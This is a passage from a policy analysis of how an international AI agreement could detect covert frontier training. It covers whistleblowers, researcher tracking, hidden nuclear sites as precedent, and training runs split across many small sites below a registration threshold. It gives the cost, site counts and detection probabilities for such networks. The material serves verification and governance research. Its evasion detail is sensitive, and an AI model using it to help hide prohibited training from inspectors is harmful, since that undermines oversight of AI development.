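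The number of researchers depends more on the project's goal. Scher and colleagues counted the people credited on several leading models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for Kimi K2. DeepSeek-V3's training run would need only about 870 H100s for 100 days. Building a site that size would take about 26 worker-years, so the 199 people credited on the model could outnumber the builders.

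A covert project could need fewer researchers if it copied published methods, and it could test many new ideas on very little hardware. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable, so investigators would have to learn about the research from the people doing it.

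The number of insiders strongly affects the chance of a leak. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing the project, independently of the others. With 3,000 insiders, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 95%. With 300 it is 26%, and with 30 it is 3%. If the 300 had to keep quiet only for a 100-day training run, the chance would fall to about 8%. The true rate could be much higher or lower, and many builders wouldn't know what the building was for.

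Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers highly at every size, arguing that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would probably involve many people. This argument is convincing at 100,000 chips but not at 16, where a handful of people could do all the work.

### Rewards, protection and interviews

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He models rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement couldn't copy this directly, because a secret government project might never pay a fine. The agreement's members would have to set up a fund and decide in advance how much to pay for information.

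Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their draft. They note that governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries. The draft offers protection instead:

- It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk.
- It cancels any contract that would stop them from reporting a violation.
- Members offer asylum, travel documents and help with secure transit.

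The asylum provision has precedents. A 1949 American law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. International nuclear safeguards, however, contain no explicit protection for whistleblowers. Asylum helps only people who can leave the country, and a government running a secret project could stop its staff and their families from traveling. A rule against retaliation would do little to deter a government that was already breaking the agreement's main prohibition.

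Another proposal is for national leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 directive in which CIA Director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled about 700 pages. But Schlesinger wanted to know about past abuses, whereas a leader who had ordered a secret project could make the proposed declaration without meaning it.

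Inspectors can interview staff without waiting for an insider to come forward. Wasil and colleagues suggest holding interviews regularly. This would also help informants, who wouldn't stand out for talking to an inspector if all their coworkers had to do the same. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher's home government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects researchers from foreign pressure, but it could put a representative of the suspected government in the room. Inspectors would learn more if they could speak to people privately.

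Lie detectors could in principle make the answers more credible. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their personnel, but Scher notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose that 20 of 5,000 researchers work on a secret project, and that a test catches 80% of liars while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 of the 20, along with 498 innocent people. Scher argues that even a weak signal could justify a closer look, but investigating all 514 people would be a substantial task.

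### Following the researchers

Investigators could instead look for people who have disappeared from normal professional life. MIRI's draft calls for monitoring the employment of people who have worked on restricted or related topics, and for placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher also suggests using financial intelligence, which could reveal hiring or chip rentals, and systematically reading scientific papers, as nuclear inspectors already do. Travel records might help too, for example if several specialists kept visiting the same remote town.

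The best-known precedent is from 1942. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign colleagues had responded and found no responses. Leading physicists in the United States and Britain had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret because someone was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

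Flyorov was right, and he needed no access to any secret site. But his evidence didn't show where the work was happening or how far it had got. By then, the Soviet government also had reports about it from spies in Britain.

The same inference would be harder to make under an AI agreement. Flyorov noticed the silence because physicists would normally have published. If an agreement banned frontier research, researchers who obeyed it would stop publishing along with those who worked in secret. Thousands would also change jobs at about the same time, which would make it harder for investigators to work out who had gone missing.

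How well tracking works depends on how many people investigators have to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. If investigators couldn't verify the current work of 10% of the people on their list, they would have 500 cases to follow up if the list covered only the companies' technical staff, and 7,000 if it covered conference attendees.

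The method would also stop working if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would then need only computing power, as Scher argues. Such a project might have a few technicians and no researchers whose absence anyone would notice.

### The civil liberties objection

Tracking people because of what they know threatens their freedom, and most of them will have done nothing wrong. The authorities could also use the records to find dissidents or suppress research they disliked. Scher lists political repression and excessive surveillance among the main risks of his own proposals. He considers whistleblower programs minimally invasive but says some other measures would need extremely careful implementation. He also points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people.

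Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse researcher tracking for authoritarian purposes. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give between one and ten people unrivaled power. They also note that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research. To limit abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency.

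The reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives others little reason to accept the tracking. It also compares two political futures and leaves more immediate questions open, such as whether a researcher could refuse an interview or appeal against being on the list. An agreement would have to settle these questions, partly because researchers who feel watched by their own government may be less willing to contact foreign inspectors, which could make hidden facilities harder to detect.

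### Three secret nuclear sites

Governments have hidden nuclear facilities underground and in remote places, and other governments have found some of them.

| Site | Construction began | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | By mid-2002 | August 14, 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran | By 2006, with earlier work from 2002 to 2004 | Several years before disclosure | September 25, 2009 |
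| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | Building noticed after 2005, recognized as a reactor in 2007 | April 24, 2008 |

Natanz is a uranium enrichment plant with large underground halls. An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed it at a press conference in Washington and described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. American intelligence reportedly already knew about it. Four months after the press conference, an independent research institute used commercial satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first visited in February 2003.

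Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on September 21, 2009, four days before the American, French and British leaders announced it. Iran dated the project to the second half of 2007, but the IAEA's report of November 2009 cites satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. American officials said they had watched the site for several years but had waited to accuse Iran because, early in construction, the site could have served several purposes. They said little about what had first led them to it.

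In September 2007, Israel bombed Al Kibar, a nuclear reactor in the eastern Syrian desert. American intelligence officials said the following April that they had known for years about contacts between Syria and North Korea, and that in 2005 they had received information pointing to a project in eastern Syria. Satellite images then showed a large, unexplained building whose walls and roof hid the features of a reactor. The officials became confident about its purpose only in the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside.

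All three sites were visible to satellites during construction, but images alone didn't establish what they were for. Analysts first learned where to look for Al Kibar from other intelligence, and an informed group told the public about Natanz. These cases support the emphasis on human sources, but also show how slow such sources can be. The Al Kibar project was about six years old, and the reactor nearly finished, when the photographs arrived.

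### How far the nuclear record carries over

Baker (2023) reviewed several decades of nuclear verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that the strongest widely used system for each of three kinds of treaty has had no known major failure. An earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons did much worse. It concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. In every known case, the secret program ended or was discovered before it produced a weapon.

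The stronger systems have a good record, but over few cases. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each system. If there were three and the system caught them all, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The record also omits any site that nobody found. We know about Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar because they were found, so they show that discovery is possible but not how often it happens.

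AI sites also leave nothing like the uranium particles that can stay on surfaces after nuclear equipment has gone. The IAEA found such particles at Al Kibar in June 2008, although Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. If the operators of a hidden AI site removed the chips, inspectors might find just an empty room and its cooling equipment. They could still look for heavy power cables or delivery records, but these wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a model there.

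AI equipment is also less revealing than the thousands of specialized centrifuges an enrichment plant needs. Few buyers have any reason to own those centrifuges, while AI chips have millions of legitimate users and the cooling and power equipment for them has even more. Scher concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centers are the only part of it with a notable physical footprint.

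Investigators also had more time in the nuclear cases. Each project took years to build, and at Al Kibar investigators needed nearly all of that time. A large AI site also takes a long time to build, so investigators would have time to recruit informants and compare satellite images. But a few hundred chips in an existing building could finish a prohibited run within months.

Baker's conclusion is cautiously optimistic, but it depends on substantial preparation and on AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips. His proposed checks also rely on mechanisms built into those chips. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful for a project with 10,000 chips or more, whose construction work and staff resemble those of a secret nuclear program. It gives little reason to expect the same success for a site with 290 older chips.

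## Whether splitting a run across small sites hides it

A violator with thousands of chips could divide one training run among many small sites. Each site would be harder to recognize, but searchers would have many more chances to find one, and finding one might expose the rest.

### How sites can share a run

In ordinary training, chips combine their adjustments to the model after every batch of examples, which requires very fast links between them. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for much longer before the sites combine results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites an experiment in which sites trained on up to 500 batches between exchanges, with only a small loss in performance.

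Companies already split training runs across sites openly. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained across several data centers, and expect the practice to spread because power is scarce at any one site. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. In the paper's tests, models trained with its method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

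These projects used a few large sites. Adding more sites reduces performance because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run would need about 3.5 times as much computing at 625 sites as at one, and 6 times as much at 10,000.

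### What MIRI found below its own line

In April 2026, MIRI reported a gap in its draft agreement's registration threshold of 16 H100s, which was meant partly to prevent hidden networks of small sites. The agreement already treated chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so a large hidden network would have been illegal. But no single site would have looked like a violation, and an owner whose site was discovered could have denied doing anything prohibited.

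Robi Rahman of MIRI published the full analysis in May, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* He built a simulator based on published experiments and used it to find the cheapest network of sites, each no larger than 16 H100-equivalents, for each size of training run.

| Run size (FLOP) | Comparable model or limit | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's prohibited level | 2 | $1.6 million |
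| 3.3 x 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues' prohibited level | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 x 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | Reporting level in a California law | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls these costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for someone with a strong reason to build advanced AI. The costs include hardware but not buildings or staff.

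The estimates assume ordinary home internet connections, plenty of training data, and a run of 740 days. Rahman chose such a long run because he expects an agreement to slow progress in chips and algorithms. At today's pace, a later project with better hardware and methods would overtake any run longer than about four and a half months.

Each network in the table is the cheapest that can reach its own target in 740 days, so in six months it would complete only about a quarter of the work. Rahman says the networks would still exceed the relevant limits by wide margins in that time. This is true of the larger networks under MIRI's limit, since the 34 sites would perform about 2.5 x 10^24 operations, but the two-site network would fall well short of 10^24.

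The 625-site network has about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Rahman estimates that splitting them up wastes 85% of their work, so the same chips at one site could do the network's 740-day run in about 113 days. The network's model would also be worse, because each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. In Rahman's simulator, the result is equivalent to a run of only 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP with an ideally sized model.

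All of these figures go far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 x 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's prohibited level. It had about 20 participants, each with eight recent Nvidia chips, according to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*. That is roughly 18 H100-equivalents per participant, so the sites were about the same size as those in the 625-site example, but there were only about one-thirtieth as many. Rahman based his main efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. He considers the basic finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

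### The memory threshold

MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below 16 H100-equivalents of computing power and still hold a large model. Under the new definition, a cluster must also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

According to Rahman, this reduces the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A violator could train the smaller model and accept lower quality, or split a larger one across several sites and lose efficiency. Either way, Rahman estimates that matching the original quality would take about five times as many sites. The April post says the change would nearly double the cost, while the later paper estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a 10^25 run.

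The threshold would add little burden for ordinary owners, since Rahman expects research workstations and standard H100 servers to remain well below it. But the cheapest networks in his table for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already have no more than 1,280 gigabytes per site, so the new rule would not make a run at MIRI's prohibited level harder.

### Fainter sites, but more of them

A site with 16 H100s draws only about 16 kilowatts, far less than the 100-chip sites that Koopmanschap and Barten consider too ordinary to recognize from outside. *Beyond Training* (2026) also warns that spreading out a run undermines any search for a single high-power site. The total load would still be about 10 MW, but it would be divided among the 625 sites.

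Splitting a run across small sites doesn't reduce the number of chips a violator has to obtain. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can use computing power, not how much they need. Because a split run wastes so much work, a violator in a hurry would need several times more chips than at a single site. Chip tracing and financial investigation therefore become more useful. Rahman thinks a private company in a market economy could not easily hide hundreds of millions of dollars in purchases, though a government could.

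The extra network links are less helpful for detection. Kryś and colleagues suggest that investigators could look for unusual data volumes between sites, but expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information. Rahman rates internet monitoring as very ineffective because the traffic is encrypted and no heavier than an ordinary household's. He also rejects limits on internet speed, because limits strict enough to work would hurt everyone else.

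More sites also mean more landlords, deliveries and visits by technicians. The April post says a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that its owner could never rule out a technician reporting it. But the largest network in Rahman's table has 4,706 sites, and the one for 10^25 FLOP has 34.

### The chance of finding at least one site

Let q be the chance that searchers discover a particular site before the run ends. If discoveries are independent and any one exposes the whole network, the chance of catching a network of n sites is 1 - (1 - q)^n. The table applies this formula to Rahman's networks, with an extra row for a 10^25 run that needs five times as many sites because of the memory threshold.

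| Sites | Chance of exposure if q = 0.1% | Chance of exposure if q = 1% | q needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (10^24 FLOP) | 0.2% | 2% | 29% |
| 34 (10^25) | 3% | 29% | 2% |
| 170 (10^25 with the memory threshold) | 16% | 82% | 0.4% |
| 625 (3.8 x 10^25) | 46% | over 99% | 0.11% |
| 4,706 (10^26) | 99% | over 99% | 0.015% |

Even a poor search could expose a large run. Investigators who found only one in every 900 small sites would have an even chance of exposing the 625-site network. For a run at MIRI's limit, the number of sites would barely help them, because a violator who could spend two years on it would need only two sites.

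Splitting 10,000 chips across a network of small sites helps the violator only if the network is less likely to be found than a single large site. If searchers had a 90% chance of finding the large site, they would need about a 1 in 270 chance of finding each small site to be equally likely to find the network.

The longer run also gives searchers more time. If each site had a 0.1% chance of discovery every 100 days, its chance over 740 days would be about 0.7%, and the chance of exposing the 625-site network would be 99%. A violator could stop early to reduce the risk, but the model would be less capable.

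These results assume that the violator keeps every site below 16 H100s. Sites above that threshold must be registered, but exceeding it doesn't in itself make a site visible. A government already breaking the agreement might instead use 100 sites of 100 chips each. At q = 0.1%, its chance of exposure would be about 10%, compared with 46% for 625 sites. Each larger site would itself be a violation and would probably be somewhat easier to find, but nobody has measured how much q would rise.

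### When sites share a weakness

Discoveries probably wouldn't be independent, because one organization would plan, pay for and maintain all the sites. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the organization hides its sites well, giving each a 0.01% chance of discovery, and a 10% chance that it hides them badly, giving each a 0.91% chance. The average chance per site is still 0.1%, but the chance of finding at least one of the 625 sites falls from 46% to 15%. If the sites were so alike that searchers would find either all of them or none, the chance would be only 0.1%, however many there were.

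A shared supplier or bank account could help the searchers, because it might lead them to every site at once. If that link had a separate 30% chance of exposing the network, the total chance of detection would rise from 46% to about 63%.

The sites are also linked by their staff. Rahman argues that a leak becomes more likely as sites are added, because each one needs people to install and maintain it, but the same people can look after many sites. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, 10,000 chips would have about five interruptions a day however they were divided, or about one every four months at each 16-chip site. Staff would have to travel more than at a single data center, but each site wouldn't necessarily need its own crew. At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, 0.1% per insider per year, a network with 600 insiders would have a 70% chance of a leak over two years, while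 one with 30 would have a 6% chance.

### When one find does not lead to the rest

A cluster of 16 chips, unlike an undeclared cluster of 300, is legal unless it is part of a larger network. Universities and companies would own many such clusters and wouldn't have to register them, so inspectors would have no list to check a site against. To prove a violation, they would have to show that the site's chips were working with others elsewhere.

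Rahman acknowledges that a regulator might be unable to prove this, but he thinks inspecting one site could reveal evidence of the wider operation. If a search has a chance q of finding each of n sites, and each site found has a chance r of leading to the rest, the chance of exposure becomes 1 - (1 - q x r)^n. For 625 sites, that chance is 46% when q = 1% and r = 10%, the same as when q = 0.1% and every find exposes the network.

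Rahman recommends a register of individual chips that records every owner and transfer. An unregistered chip would then be evidence of wrongdoing, even at a site below the computing limit. Investigators could also use its serial number to trace the supplier, and perhaps other buyers.

Finding one site might not stop the run either. In tests described by Douillard, training continued after groups of chips dropped out. If inspectors closed 60 of 625 sites, the others could continue with about 90% of the original computing power. Rahman therefore recommends coordinated inspections across the suspected network. Inspectors could need to visit hundreds of buildings at about the same time, so members might have to act after proving the connection at only a few sites.

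The April post concludes that the combined measures make it "highly unlikely" that such a network could stay secret. Rahman's later ratings support that conclusion more strongly for private groups than for states. He rates chip registers and whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups. Against a state, he rates whistleblower programs low, and chip registers, inspections and the memory threshold medium. He thinks the measures could still work together, but gives no value for q.

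### Measuring the discovery rate and the efficiency loss

Existing evidence gives little basis for estimating q. Even the smallest site in the satellite classifier's sample drew about 30 times as much power as a 16-chip site, and nobody knows how many small cryptocurrency mines Malaysia's police missed.

A cooperating country could measure q using small clusters that universities and companies already own. Organizers would secretly choose 300 of them and ask investigators to search for clusters of that size, using the records and powers an agreement would provide. If the investigators found none of the 300, the organizers could be 95% confident that q was below 1%. Showing that q was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clusters, so a trial would need fewer clusters to rule out a high q than to measure a low one.

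A separate trial could test whether finding one site leads investigators to the others. Several companies already run networks that train models over the internet. With the participants' consent, investigators could start with the address of one site in such a network and try to identify the rest. They should do this once with the network operator's help and once without it, because a hostile state would not help them.

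Researchers could measure the efficiency loss by training the same model at one site and then across 20, 100 and 600 separate groups of chips joined by slow links. They would need to test several model sizes, because Rahman expects larger models to lose less from splitting. They should share the detailed results only with verifiers, since a violator could use them. For the 625-site network, Epoch AI's simple extrapolation implies a 3.5-fold loss, which would let the violator finish in about 13 months. If the loss were 6.6-fold, as Rahman estimates, searchers would have two years to find the network.
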